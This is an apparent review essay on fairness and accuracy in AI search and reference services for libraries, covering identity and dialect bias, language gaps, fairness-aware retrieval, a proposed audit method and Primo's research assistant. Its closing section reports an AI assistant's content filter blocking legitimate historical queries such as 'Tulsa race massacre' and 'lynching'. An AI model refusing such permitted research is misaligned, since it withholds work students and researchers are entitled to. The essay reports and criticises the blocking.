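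That interpretation is reasonable for greetings, but less certain for the word "census". The models used it slightly more with faculty, graduate students and outside users than with undergraduates. The researchers suggest that the models associate these groups with an interest in research methods. But if "census" appears because a reply cites its source, some undergraduates are getting a population figure without the source they need to check it. Word counts can't show whether that happened, so someone would have to read the replies to the population question and compare them by role.

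The protocol also can't detect wrong answers. If a model gave men the correct population and women a figure 6,000 too high, in otherwise identical sentences, the classifiers would almost certainly miss the difference. Wang, Clark and Peña acknowledge this limit and call the protocol a first screen. Wang and colleagues were less careful in 2025, when they contrasted the models' neutrality with "substantial disparities" among human librarians. Some of the audits of librarians measured speed, completeness and accuracy, which the protocol does not, and the largest audit found equitable service overall.

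An OpenAI study cited by Wang, Clark and Peña found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies across names associated with different genders or races. But Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or from outside the United States. These results are compatible because a name at the end of an email is a weaker cue than the way someone writes or a sentence saying where they come from.

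### The extension to public libraries

The 2026 study repeated the test on the three smaller models and added questions that people bring to public libraries: how to print, sign and return a form, how to upload a résumé, and how to recover an email account. Each model answered 2,500 emails asking these questions, in the role of a librarian from one of 50 California county library systems.

None of the 18 tests for race was significant. The only significant results for sex again came from the word "dear" for Llama in the academic setting. Llama showed no detectable difference in the public library setting, where the emails asked for step-by-step help.

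The academic half of this study seems to reanalyze the old replies, because the average reply lengths are identical to those from 2025 and the percentages for "dear" differ by at most 0.1 points. It should not count as independent confirmation. However, it suggests that Llama's 2025 result on race was fragile. With a slightly different choice of words, the best classifier's margin over chance fell from 1.9 points to 0.9 and was no longer significant.

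Both studies tested sex and race separately, so they could have missed a bias that affects only Black women, for example. All the emails were in standard written English. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of them searched before replying.

### Dialect in the search query

A person's dialect affects the wording of the question a search engine receives, even if the engine never receives the name at the end of their email. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether dialect changes what a search finds. They compared health questions in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with questions in what they call White Mainstream English.

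The researchers used 112,165 question-and-answer pairs from a website where doctors reply to patients. For each question, they checked how high a search ranked the doctor's original reply. In a controlled experiment, they used software to rewrite each of 4,999 mainstream English questions three times with features of African American Language, keeping the medical content nearly the same. In a second experiment, they compared 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as having such features with 659 real mainstream English questions.

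They tested five embedding systems and BM25, the standard keyword formula. The table gives the difference in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when every correct reply comes first. A positive difference means mainstream questions got better results.

| Search method | Rewritten questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 |
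| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

All six methods did worse with African American Language in both experiments. Every difference was statistically significant except BGE-large's on real questions. For scale, if the correct reply dropped from first place to second for 10 questions in every 100, each of those questions would lose half a point and the mean would fall by 0.05.

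Unfamiliar words don't seem to explain the gap. When Tang and colleagues controlled statistically for how much the vocabulary of the two versions differed, the gaps for rewritten questions hardly changed. A simple classifier could also identify the dialect from the embeddings with a score of about 99%, so information about dialect is available to the search system, but it may not be what causes the lower rankings.

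A weakness of the controlled experiment is that its rewriting software produced questions few people would write, such as one beginning "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored". The researchers accept that such errors probably exaggerate the effect of dialect. It would be useful to compare the rewritten questions with mainstream questions containing as many random misspellings and grammatical errors, because any unusual wording might lower the ranking, whether or not it is dialect.

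The real questions have a different problem, since the two groups of patients asked about different things. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in the African American Language questions, and some topics are harder to search for. The gap was about 1.7 times as large for real questions on average, but dialect can't account for all of that gap. The agreement between the experiments is the best evidence that dialect accounts for some of it.

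A chatbot might avoid the problem by rewriting the user's question into standard search terms. Tang and colleagues tried translating the questions into mainstream English before searching, but this helped only the weaker search methods and did not close the gap. They did not test whether a model gave worse answers when the right passage ranked lower. For a model that reads the top ten passages, a lower rank may make no difference unless the right passage falls out of the top ten.

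The same study found that political wording affects search results. For each of 1,000 news stories, a language model wrote pairs of queries about the same aspect of the story, one worded as a left-leaning person might ask it and the other as a right-leaning person might. Every search method returned more articles that matched the query's political leaning. The differences were small, equivalent to one of the ten results changing from a left-leaning to a right-leaning article in every four to nine searches. Real questions from two political forums on Reddit showed a similar pattern. This unequal treatment is less obvious because each side may be happy with results that suit its views.

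### The Hindi gap

The language of a question can make a much larger difference. In the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues, six chatbots together got 79.3% of the Hindi questions right, compared with 88.9–91.3% of questions from the other five BBC services. The five chatbots other than GPT-4o mini, the weakest, got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong and 5–8% of the rest.

Accuracy in Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish was within about two and a half points of English, so the lower accuracy in Hindi does not extend to all other languages. The models could also write and reason in Hindi. When the researchers turned off search, the models got nearly 60% of the Hindi questions right, about as many as in English. GPT-5 gained the least from search in Hindi, at 15 points, compared with 31 points in English. The problem therefore seems to arise mainly when the chatbots look for and choose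 their sources.

Suzgun and colleagues point to English-language sources. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations, ahead of *Hindustan Times* at 2.5% and *Aaj Tak* at 2.2%. Among the leading Indian outlets, only *Aaj Tak* publishes mainly in Hindi. An English page may give different figures on the same subject, as in the question about Indian merchant mariners.

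This explanation is incomplete, because the chatbots relied on English sources for other languages too. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, while the most cited Russian outlet received 2.2%. Yet accuracy in Russian was close to that in English. Source divergence also made up similar shares of the errors in Hindi (38.5%) and French (39.5%). Something else must make English sources a poorer substitute for Hindi news. Perhaps English-language media cover fewer of the local events in BBC Hindi's reports, or search engines index pages in the Devanagari script less thoroughly.

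The researchers name two factors that may exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots did worse in every language. Comparing only education stories reduced the gap but did not remove it. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so someone in Delhi might have received more Hindi sources and better answers. Repeating the test from India would show how much of the gap Indian users experience.

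### Local news in Latin America

Another study of news searches, *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did vary the user's location. It compared the news sources that four language models and three search engines found for 1,901 events in nine countries. The researchers asked about each event in English and in the local language, with the location set to the United States or to the country concerned, to represent four imaginary users: a local, a tourist, a member of the diaspora and a foreigner.

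For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets in search engine results came from their own country. The share was lower for every language model, with gaps ranging from 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 11.6 for Perplexity's Sonar. The gap for GPT-4o mini was no longer significant when the researchers compared the models with Google alone, which returned the least domestic news of the three search engines. For the other three kinds of user, some models returned more domestic news than search engines and others returned less.

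The share of news sources that were domestic outlets varied more by country than between chatbots and search engines. Domestic outlets averaged more than half of the news sources only in Brazil and Argentina. Their share generally rose with the number of websites registered in a country, so people in countries with a small online press rely more on foreign outlets for news about their own country, whichever service they use.

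Kerche and colleagues also measured whether a service kept using the same few outlets. They took one outlet at random from each of two answers and calculated the chance that the two were the same. If that chance is 1 in 100, the service has an "effective number" of 100 outlets, as if it chose evenly from a list of 100.

For questions in English about events in a single country, every language model drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines did. For questions in the local language, Grok 3 used a wider range of outlets than the search engines, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity used a narrower one. The paper's subtitle states that language models use "less local and diverse news than search engines", but this is too broad for users who search in Spanish, Portuguese or French.

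Some of the differences may come from how the researchers counted sources. For GPT-4o mini, they could see only the sources it cited, but for the other models they counted everything the search had retrieved. They kept the first ten results from each search engine. The events date from April and May 2025, and all four models are now old.

The study measured where sources come from but did not check the answers. A foreign news agency may report an event more reliably than a local outlet, particularly where the government controls the press. But a local outlet is more likely to include details and opinions that matter to residents, and it loses readers if chatbots leave it out. In August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. This requires OpenAI to assess the risks in how it selects sources and lets approved researchers request data, so outsiders may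 soon be able to examine source selection more directly.

### Biased content about groups

Search can also affect how an answer portrays people. Kerche and colleagues describe an experiment on cultural knowledge in which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared models without web access with a version of Gemini that used Google Search. Search made the answers slightly more accurate but also made the model more likely to choose a stereotype in tests designed to detect them. A web search for a country's customs will find many pages that repeat familiar generalisations, so the same pages could cause both effects.

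Removing biased documents may not be enough to prevent biased answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave models document collections that were unscreened, partly screened or fully screened for bias. Retrieval could lead to biased answers even with the fully screened collection.

One possible reason is that retrieved text makes a model more likely to give a definite answer. Suppose a test describes an old man and a young man in a library and asks which of them could not use the computer. The description doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Even an unprejudiced article with accurate statistics on age and computer use may lead the model to pick the old man if it retrieves the article. This would resemble the results of Xie and colleagues, whose models became less likely to decline unanswerable questions when they could search.

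Model size also seems to affect fairness. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that retrieval often increased unfairness in models below roughly 8 billion parameters. Its examples were Llama-3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, which came out in 2023 and 2024. This result matters for a library that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patrons' privacy, but it is weak evidence about the much larger models behind today's commercial chatbots.

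The bias of a whole system is also hard to predict from its parts. Tang and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found that the biases of the document collection, the search method and the model don't simply add up. A model might correct a slant in the documents or exaggerate it. Tang and colleagues used much newer search methods than these earlier studies, but they measured only the retrieved documents, so their experiments don't show whether a current model would correct a slant or exaggerate it.

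## Measuring faithfulness and fairness together

In its code of ethics, the American Library Association commits librarians to "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests." Researchers who study AI services have mostly tested accuracy and bias separately. Wang and colleagues, who quote the code, ended their 2025 audit by calling for research on faithfulness alongside fairness, and on how database searching affects equal service and the spread of false information. Wang, Clark and Peña repeated the call in 2026.

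### What separate tests miss

Wang, Clark and Peña concede that comparing wording can't show whether one group gets less accurate answers than another. Faithfulness scores don't show whether the search finds worse documents for some people. If a model answers a question asked in Hindi by accurately copying the wrong details from an English page, it still gets a perfect score.

Suppose a chatbot serves two groups of people, with these invented results:

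| | Share of questions | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 94% | 0.95 |
| Group B | 20% | 74% | 0.95 |
| Everyone | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |

Out of 1,000 questions, Group A asks 800 and gets 48 wrong answers, while Group B asks 200 and gets 52. The overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%, so a library that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the service was good and miss the gap between the groups.

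If each answer makes a single claim, at least 21 of every 100 answers to Group B are faithful to a source but wrong, because 95 are faithful and only 74 are right. For Group A, the same subtraction gives at least 1. Most of Group B's errors therefore come from the sources the search finds, so training the model to follow its sources more closely would not correct them.

Faithfulness and fairness can be tested together without confusing them, even though they are different concepts. A single answer can be faithful, whereas group fairness is a comparison between many answers. A joint test scores the same answers for both truth and support, then compares the groups. Separate tests on different questions could not show that most of Group B's wrong answers were faithful.

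But merging the results into one number would be a mistake. If a library subtracted the gap between groups from the average accuracy, this chatbot would score 90 − 20 = 70, the same as a chatbot that was right 70% of the time for everyone. The first chatbot needs better sources for Group B, while the second performs poorly for both groups. Average accuracy can also rise while one group's results get worse. If a new search engine raised Group A's accuracy to 96% and lowered Group B's to 70%, overall accuracy would rise to 90.8%.

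### Trade-offs between measures

Changes to a search can improve one measure and worsen another. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave four small open models questions with two acceptable answers. The 220 gender questions each offered a man and a woman, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for a philosopher whose work had impact. Another 200 questions offered a liberal and a conservative view on a political topic. The bias score runs from −1 (the model always picks the man or the liberal view) to 1 (it always picks the woman or the conservative view).

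Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.72 on politics and −0.07 on gender. With one to five retrieved documents, its political score moved to between −0.30 and −0.24, much more balanced, but its gender score moved to between −0.80 and −0.66. The document collections explain much of this. The political one had as many liberal statements as conservative ones, while about three-quarters of the biographies were of men.

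The researchers then tried to correct the bias by choosing documents differently. They varied the leaning of the document in each position of the prompt, measured the effect on the answers, and fitted this formula:

output bias = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + wₖ × Eₖ + b

Here E₁ is the average leaning of the documents in first position, w₁ is the influence of that position on the model, and b is mainly the model's own leaning. The researchers' software, FARO, looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted bias within 0.1 of zero. The measured bias was within that range in 17 of 24 combinations of model, subject and number of documents.

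This balance reduces relevance. On the scale Zhao and colleagues used, the most relevant of 20 candidate documents scores 1 and the least relevant scores 0. With two documents, FARO moved Llama's political score from −0.26 to −0.04 and kept relevance at 0.98. It moved the gender score from −0.80 to 0.02, but relevance fell to 0.89 because there were fewer biographies of women to choose from. Zhao and colleagues could not measure any loss of accuracy, because both answers to every question were acceptable. In a reference service, a less relevant document might be the county's population table instead of the city's.

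A service can also achieve equality by lowering its quality. Without documents, Mistral 7B refused all 220 gender questions, so its bias score was a perfect 0. Gemma 2 9B scored −0.03, close to perfect, but it answered only seven of the questions, and the score implies that it chose the man every time. Zhao and colleagues don't treat refusals as evidence of fairness and recommend reporting the share of questions answered alongside the bias score.

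The same objection applies to gaps in accuracy. Lowering Group A's accuracy to 74% would make the two groups equal and add 160 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, without helping anyone in Group B. A library can guard against this by requiring that no group's accuracy falls.

### Gaps that cancel out

Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a limit of this kind in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They tried to reduce a gender gap without losing more than half a percentage point of accuracy on any topic, measured on a separate set of questions. Each of their questions came with a man and a woman who both fitted it, so the right reply was "both". The gap is the share of replies that named only the man minus the share that named only the woman.

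Llama 3 8B favoured men on questions about actors and filmmakers, and women on questions about human rights. Across nine topics, the gap averaged about 1.7 percentage points, ignoring its direction. When direction was included, opposite gaps cancelled out and the average was −0.04 points, which makes the model look almost perfectly fair.

Testing only the search would have been misleading. On eight of the nine topics, it was more likely to put the woman's Wikipedia article in the top five results than the man's, but the model still favoured the man on four topics.

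As a remedy, the researchers retrained the reranker separately for each topic. They had the model answer each question five times from a single document to find which candidate that document favoured. They then trained the reranker to rank documents higher if they favoured the candidate from the neglected group. The table compares this method with two others on two question sets, RoMQA and TREC Fair Ranking. Gaps are absolute differences in percentage points.

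| Method | RoMQA gap | RoMQA accuracy | TREC gap | TREC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.69 | 55.1% | 1.56 | 89.9% |
| Reranker trained for correct replies | 1.70 | 56.1% | 1.56 | 89.9% |
| Documents balanced by gender | 1.93 | 55.4% | 1.12 | 92.1% |
| Reranker retrained for each topic | 0.83 | 55.2% | 0.94 | 90.2% |

Training for correct replies raised accuracy on RoMQA by one point but did not narrow the gap. Balancing the documents by gender widened the gap on one set of questions and narrowed it on the other. Retraining by topic cut the gap by 51% on RoMQA and 40% on TREC, with no loss of accuracy.

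The absolute changes behind those percentages are less impressive, at under one point. The gap was larger in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, where the method reduced it from 3.0 to 2.0 points. A single reranker trained on all nine topics did not help, because it pushed most topics towards the male candidate whichever way they had leaned before.

Park and colleagues warn that even their own average hides what happens on individual topics. In medicine, for example, the gap was only about half a point, well below the average, and it rose slightly after retraining. But the model gave the right reply to only 17.7% of the medical questions, the lowest rate of any topic. The gap alone would make medicine look like one of the lesser problems.

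### American answers and varied sources

Giving everyone the same answer can be unfair. Suppose a person in Ohio and a person in Kenya ask how long a landlord has to return a deposit, and both get the same reply about Ohio law, with a link to the statute. The replies are equally faithful and cite the same source, but only the person in Ohio gets the right answer.

In WildSEEK, Ceron and colleagues measured how often chatbots defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when the question did not indicate a country. Across three models, this happened in 9.1% of replies without search and 13.1% with it. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly with search, so the overall rise must have come from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or both. As with the factuality scores, the researchers tested only whether search improved results, so the rise may be due to chance.

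The study used a language model to judge the replies. Across the study's criteria, the model caught 75% of the failures that human labelers found, and 87% of the failures it flagged were real. Because it missed more failures than it wrongly flagged, the true failure rates are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

The same study measured the variety of the sources that each model retrieved. One measure is the number of different websites. Another is evenness, known as Pielou's J:

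J = H ÷ log D, where H = −Σ p × log p

D is the number of websites and p is each site's share of the retrieved sources. If a model uses four sites equally, J is 1. If it takes 97 of every 100 sources from one site and one from each of the others, J is about 0.12. These are the results for factual questions with search on:

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
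| Different websites | 802 | 4,950 | 5,844 |
| Evenness (J) | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Highly credible sources | 77.0% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| Factuality score | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.852 |

No model comes first on every measure. GPT-5.4 drew on the fewest websites but had the largest share of highly credible sources. Gemini had the smallest share of credible sources but the highest factuality score. Three models are too few to establish how these measures are related. Also, a model that opens more pages per answer will naturally reach more websites.

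The credibility measure may also be unfair because it relies on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers only Western sources. If a reliable Kenyan newspaper is missing from those ratings, a model gets no credit for finding it for a Kenyan user. All the questions were in English, and the study did not compare accuracy for people in different countries.

### A test that a library could run

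These three studies measured bias in what the answers contained, without varying who was asking. A library could test for unequal service and accuracy together, using several hundred questions from its own records whose answers librarians have checked. Some should contain a false premise or have no known answer, so that declining is sometimes the right response. The test would have four steps:

1. Write matched versions of each question that differ only in an identity cue, such as a name, dialect, language or stated role. A fluent speaker should check that versions in different languages or dialects have the same meaning.
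2. Put every version to the service with search on and with search off, in random order and within a few days, because both the web and the models change.
3. Split each reply into claims and mark every claim true or false. With search on, also mark whether the retrieved documents support it. With search off there are no documents, so only truth can count.
4. Record whether the service declined to answer and how good its sources were, including whether they covered the right place and date and whether the person could open them.

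*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) provides a template for the first step. Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They scored accuracy but not faithfulness, since the models were not answering from retrieved documents.

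Scoring each claim for both truth and support helps to locate a fault:

| | Supported by the documents | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| True | A good answer | The model probably used its training, and the person can't check the answer |
| False | The search found a wrong or unsuitable source | The model misread its source or added something |

If one group gets more false claims than others and the retrieved documents support the extra claims, the library should check the search first. If the documents don't support them, the model is the more likely cause.

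Some differences in the answers groups receive will be legitimate, such as a more technical reply for a professor or a different answer to a legal question in each country. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between treating everyone consistently and adapting to context, and leave the choice to libraries. A library should make that choice before it sees the results. It could let tone, length and level of explanation vary with a person's role, but require the same accuracy and access to sources for everyone. It should also score the claim that answers the question separately from the rest of the reply, because a longer reply to a professor gives the model more chances to get a detail wrong.

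### Comparing the gains from search

Running the test with search on and off shows whether search helps one group more than another:

difference in gain = (A_on − A_off) − (B_on − B_off)

A_on is Group A's accuracy with search and A_off is its accuracy without search. B_on and B_off are the same measures for Group B. Suppose search raises Group A's accuracy from 84% to 94% and Group B's from 70% to 74%. The difference in gain is 10 − 4 = 6 points. Search helps both groups, but the gap between them grows from 14 points to 20.

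In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) treat equal gains and equal final accuracy as separate conditions for fairness. The two conflict when groups start with unequal accuracy. In this example, equal gains would have preserved the 14-point gap, and closing it would have required a larger gain for Group B. For a reference service, final accuracy seems more important, since people rely on the final answer. Comparing gains is useful mainly for finding out whether search contributes to the gap.

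The experiment applied these conditions to the subjects of questions, such as popular and obscure places, rather than to the people asking. Two small models wrote Wikipedia articles from titles, and titles from articles, with and without retrieved examples. The score was the output's overlap with the real text, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. Retrieval raised the average score for every combination of model, search method, subject and task, but it usually also widened the gaps between groups.

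The results for geography articles show why such gaps need careful interpretation. When Gemma 2 9B wrote the articles, the gap between the best and worst of four popularity groups grew from 8.3 points without retrieval to between 16.8 and 20.8 with it. The researchers also grouped the articles by the first letter of the title, and the gap between the best and worst of those groups grew from 4.0 points to between 8.9 and 12.4. There is no obvious reason for retrieval to favour places with certain initials, and the geography set had only 144 questions, about 36 per group, so much of the second increase may be chance.

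### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends on how small a gap the library wants to detect. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% for one group and 85% for another. The usual formula for the number of questions per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real gap, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85,

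n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680.

Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer questions. About 50 per group would be enough to detect the difference between 94% and 74%. The 2025 library audit collected 2,500 replies each from most models, or about 208 for each of 12 combinations of sex and race. If researchers had scored those replies for accuracy, they could have detected a difference between 90% and 80% for any two combinations, but probably not one between 90% and 85%.

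Matched questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because a hard question tends to be hard for both groups. If 7.5% of questions get a right answer only for Group A and 2.5% only for Group B, the gap is again five points, but about 310 matched questions would be enough. Asking the same 100 questions seven times would not adequately replace asking 700 different ones, because the result would still depend heavily on which 100 the library chose.

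Comparing the two groups' gains from search takes more questions, because each of the four accuracy figures adds uncertainty. If both groups scored 70% without search, and one scored 90% and the other 85% with it, the library would need about 2,000 questions per group, assuming all the results are independent. Asking matched questions in all four conditions should reduce that number too.

Grading errors further increase the number of questions needed. If the grader is wrong about one answer in ten, whether the answer is right or wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 85% appear as 82% and 78%. The measured gap shrinks to four points, and the library needs about 1,560 questions per group instead of 680. Uneven errors are worse, because a grader less reliable in Hindi than in English could create a gap where none exists. More questions wouldn't fix this, so people fluent in each language should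 check a sample of the grades.

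## Librarians, library databases and the checking of answers

If an AI service gets one question in ten wrong, whether that is good enough depends partly on how often librarians get questions wrong. Librarians usually quote a figure of close to half the time, known as the 55 percent rule, which comes from covert tests in the 1980s.

### The 55 percent rule

In a covert test, people posing as library users ask prepared questions, and the staff don't know that anyone is assessing them. In the summer and autumn of 1983, testers put the same 40 questions to 60 public library outlets in Maryland. Dudak, in *The Myth of Half Right Reference*, traced the rule to this test and reprinted the results, shown here with the two kinds of partial answer combined:

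| What the tester received | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer with a source | 918 | 38% |
| Correct answer without a source | 399 | 17% |
| A source containing the answer | 242 | 10% |
| Directions within the library that led to the answer | 202 | 8% |
| No answer, but a referral elsewhere | 175 | 7% |
| Wrong answer | 136 | 6% |
| Directions within the library that did not lead to the answer | 125 | 5% |
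| No answer and no directions | 120 | 5% |
| Partial answer | 83 | 3% |

The original researchers, Gers and Seward, counted only the top two rows as correct, for a total of 55%. Dudak also counts the sources, the useful directions and the referrals as correct, and gets 80.7% correct and 15.9% incorrect. Her recount is generous, because someone sent to another institution still has no answer.

The staff mostly failed by not answering. When they gave a full answer, it was right 91% of the time (1,317 of 1,453). Artificial Analysis calculates a language model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it didn't answer correctly. The same calculation for the staff would give 136 ÷ 1,083, or about 13%. That is close to Gemini 4 Carbon's 11%, but the two tests have no questions in common, so their results can't be used to rank librarians against models.

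Other covert tests found a worse pattern. Whitlatch's *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (1989) cites Hernon and McClure's test of government documents questions. In 96 of the 149 failures, staff gave wrong data. In 30 they said they didn't know and made no referral, and in 23 they wrongly said the library did not own the source.

Whitlatch objects mainly that such tests cover only a small part of the job. In her survey of five academic libraries in California, 11.3% of questions were requests for a specific fact and 18.0% were for a particular work. The other 70.7% were for help with a subject or with using the library's sources. The librarians also rated factual questions as less familiar than the rest, although the testers had assumed factual questions were easy. Of the users with factual questions, 78.6% reported finding everything they needed,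 but there were only 28 of them, and users can't always tell when an answer is wrong.

The score also depends largely on which questions the testers choose. If they drop those that everybody or nobody answers correctly, they push the average towards the middle, whatever the quality of the service.

Later researchers studied real questions instead. Pomerantz, Luo and McClure (2006) describe a study by Saxton and Richardson that took a random sample of questions asked at reference desks. For *Not Dead Yet!*, Radford and Connaway (2013) read transcripts from library chat services. Between 2004 and 2006, 78% of the replies to short factual questions were correct and complete and cited a source, compared with 90% in 2010. Each period had roughly 170 to 180 answers, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This standard is stricter than accuracy alone, because a correct answer without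 a source fails. For factual questions that people actually ask, 90% is probably a fairer human baseline than 55%.

### Research assistants inside library databases

Most large database companies now offer AI tools. Some search for sources, some summarise a single article, and some do both. Leiden University's guide *AI in Academic Databases*, updated in October 2026, describes many of them.

| Tool | What it does | Text it works from | Range |
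|---|---|---|---|
| Primo Research Assistant | Finds five sources and summarises them | Abstracts | Many publishers, with large gaps |
| Scopus AI | Finds documents and summarises them | Abstracts, from 2003 onwards | Many publishers |
| Web of Science Research Assistant | Finds documents and writes a cited answer | Titles and abstracts | Many publishers |
| EBSCO Natural Language Search | Turns a question into a Boolean query | Database records | Many publishers |
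| EBSCO AI Insights | Lists two to five key points | One chosen article | Many publishers |
| JSTOR's research tool | Answers questions about a text | One chosen text, in full | Many publishers |
| ScienceDirect Reading Assistant | Answers questions about an article | One open article | Elsevier |
| Oxford Academic's AI Discovery Assistant | Finds ten results | Titles, abstracts and other record details | Oxford University Press |

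The row for Scopus comes from Elsevier's support page, *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*. The starting year matters for historical questions because Scopus AI would not search, for example, a 1965 article about a city's growth.

Library sources disagree about whether these tools use the full text of articles. In Clemson Libraries' *Libraries adds Web of Science AI Research Assistant*, a librarian recommends such tools because they have the full text. Library Learning Space (2025), introducing a review of the Primo, Scopus and Web of Science assistants, says such tools search only titles and abstracts. The second account is more plausible because Web of Science indexes articles but doesn't hold their full text.

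Leiden recommends most of the tools on its list, with reservations. It warns that ProQuest's assistant sometimes mistakes a book chapter's title for the author's name. It labels ScienceDirect's results unstable and sees little value in its summaries, because the articles already have abstracts and highlights.

### One question through Primo

Primo is catalogue software that many university libraries use. Suppose a student asks its assistant how a city's population changed in the 1960s. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, the maker's own documentation, gives these steps:

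1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini writes several versions of the question and joins them with OR. If the question is not in English, some versions are in the student's language and others in English.
2. The software sends this query to the Central Discovery Index, a large collection of records from many publishers.
3. It takes up to 30 of the top results, compares them with the question using embeddings, and keeps five.
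4. The model writes an overview from the abstracts of those five, with numbered references.
5. The student receives the overview and the list of sources.

The search can miss the answer at any step. A query that joins alternatives with OR matches many records, and if only the top 30 are reranked, an article that the index placed 31st is left out. In *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*, the librarian Aaron Tay argues that having a model write Boolean queries does little for most users, and that ranking is the bottleneck.

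The assistant is limited even more because the model receives only an article's abstract. An article may print both census counts in a table, but its abstract will rarely include them. The assistant is therefore better suited to questions about why the city grew than to questions about how many people lived there in 1963.

The assistant also leaves out news, everything from Elsevier, JSTOR and DataCite, and records with poor abstracts. CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*, a review by an Illinois library consortium, adds that it doesn't return a library's local collections, which often hold a town's history. The reviewers found that users couldn't see these limits. A button for more results runs an ordinary Primo search that includes some of the missing publishers, but students need to know why they should press it.

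The assistant also doesn't support follow-up questions, so it can't find out whether the student means the city or the county, as a librarian would in a reference interview.

### What librarians found when they tested it

At Washington State University, Galbreath, England and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Infused Discovery Environments*, used 103 logged searches that had returned no results to compare sources from Primo Research Assistant with those from conventional searching. They found that 46.3% of the assistant's sources were on topic, compared with 45.6% from conventional searching, but the two lists had few titles in common. The assistant's overviews were mostly helpful but sometimes misrepresented how a source related to the topic.

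That tie is a better result for the assistant than it seems because, according to WSU Libraries, librarians had created the conventional searches. The users' own searches had found nothing, so a tool that matches a librarian's search could help a beginner a good deal but offer a librarian little beyond a different set of titles.

A test at the University of California San Diego was less favourable. Goldman, Turnbow and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of the Primo AI Research Assistant*, used real questions from students with general writing assignments and ran the same wording five times, but the results varied between runs. Relevance averaged 1.65 out of 3, on a scale where 1 meant that two of the five sources were on topic and 2 meant three or four. The librarians found that 55% of the results passed and recommended against turning the tool on for general writing assignments.

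Wenzler (2025), in *Comparing Primo Research Assistant to Other Academic AI Search Tools*, gave 11 unedited student questions to several services and scored the articles they returned for relevance, quality, credibility and date. Claude, a general chatbot, averaged 17.2, compared with 16.7 for Consensus and 16.0 for Elicit, both specialist services, and 15.5 for Primo, the library's own tool. These gaps could easily be chance, since there were only 11 questions and one judge, but the scores give no evidence that the library's tool finds better articles.

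All three tests date from 2025. Goldman and colleagues tested a beta version, which lacked the current version's filters for date and type of source.

### Blocked topics

In March 2025, Ex Libris released a similar assistant for Summon, its other library search product. Within a week, librarians noticed that it returned an error for "Tulsa race massacre", the 1921 attack on a Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question* describes Singley's later tests of other sensitive terms. "Rwandan genocide", "Armenian genocide", "Gaza war", "lynching", "january 6" and "covid" all failed.

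Ex Libris attributed the errors to its AI provider's safeguards and suggested rephrasing the query, for example as "tulsa black wall street". Students who already know that phrase have less need of the assistant. Illinois Tech's *When AI Shadowbans Research* traces the errors to the content filter in Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that supplied the model. Such filters screen both questions and answers for violence and hatred, and a historian's query about lynching can contain the same words as a racist's.

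The error message made this worse because users could not tell a badly worded question from a blocked one. Primo's assistant displays "We couldn't generate an answer for your question" when a query is too short or lacks context, and Summon's displayed the same sentence for a blocked topic. Singley expects that students would change their topic without telling anyone, even though an ordinary catalogue search would still have found the books.

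Clarivate, which owns Ex Libris, later acknowledged in *Guardrails for Responsible AI* that the filters had been over-sensitive. It said it had changed the settings and that searches on genocide and civil rights history now returned results, but it gave no figures for how many legitimate searches still fail. A library can check with little effort by running Singley's list again, preferably after every change of model, since a new model or provider may come with new filters.

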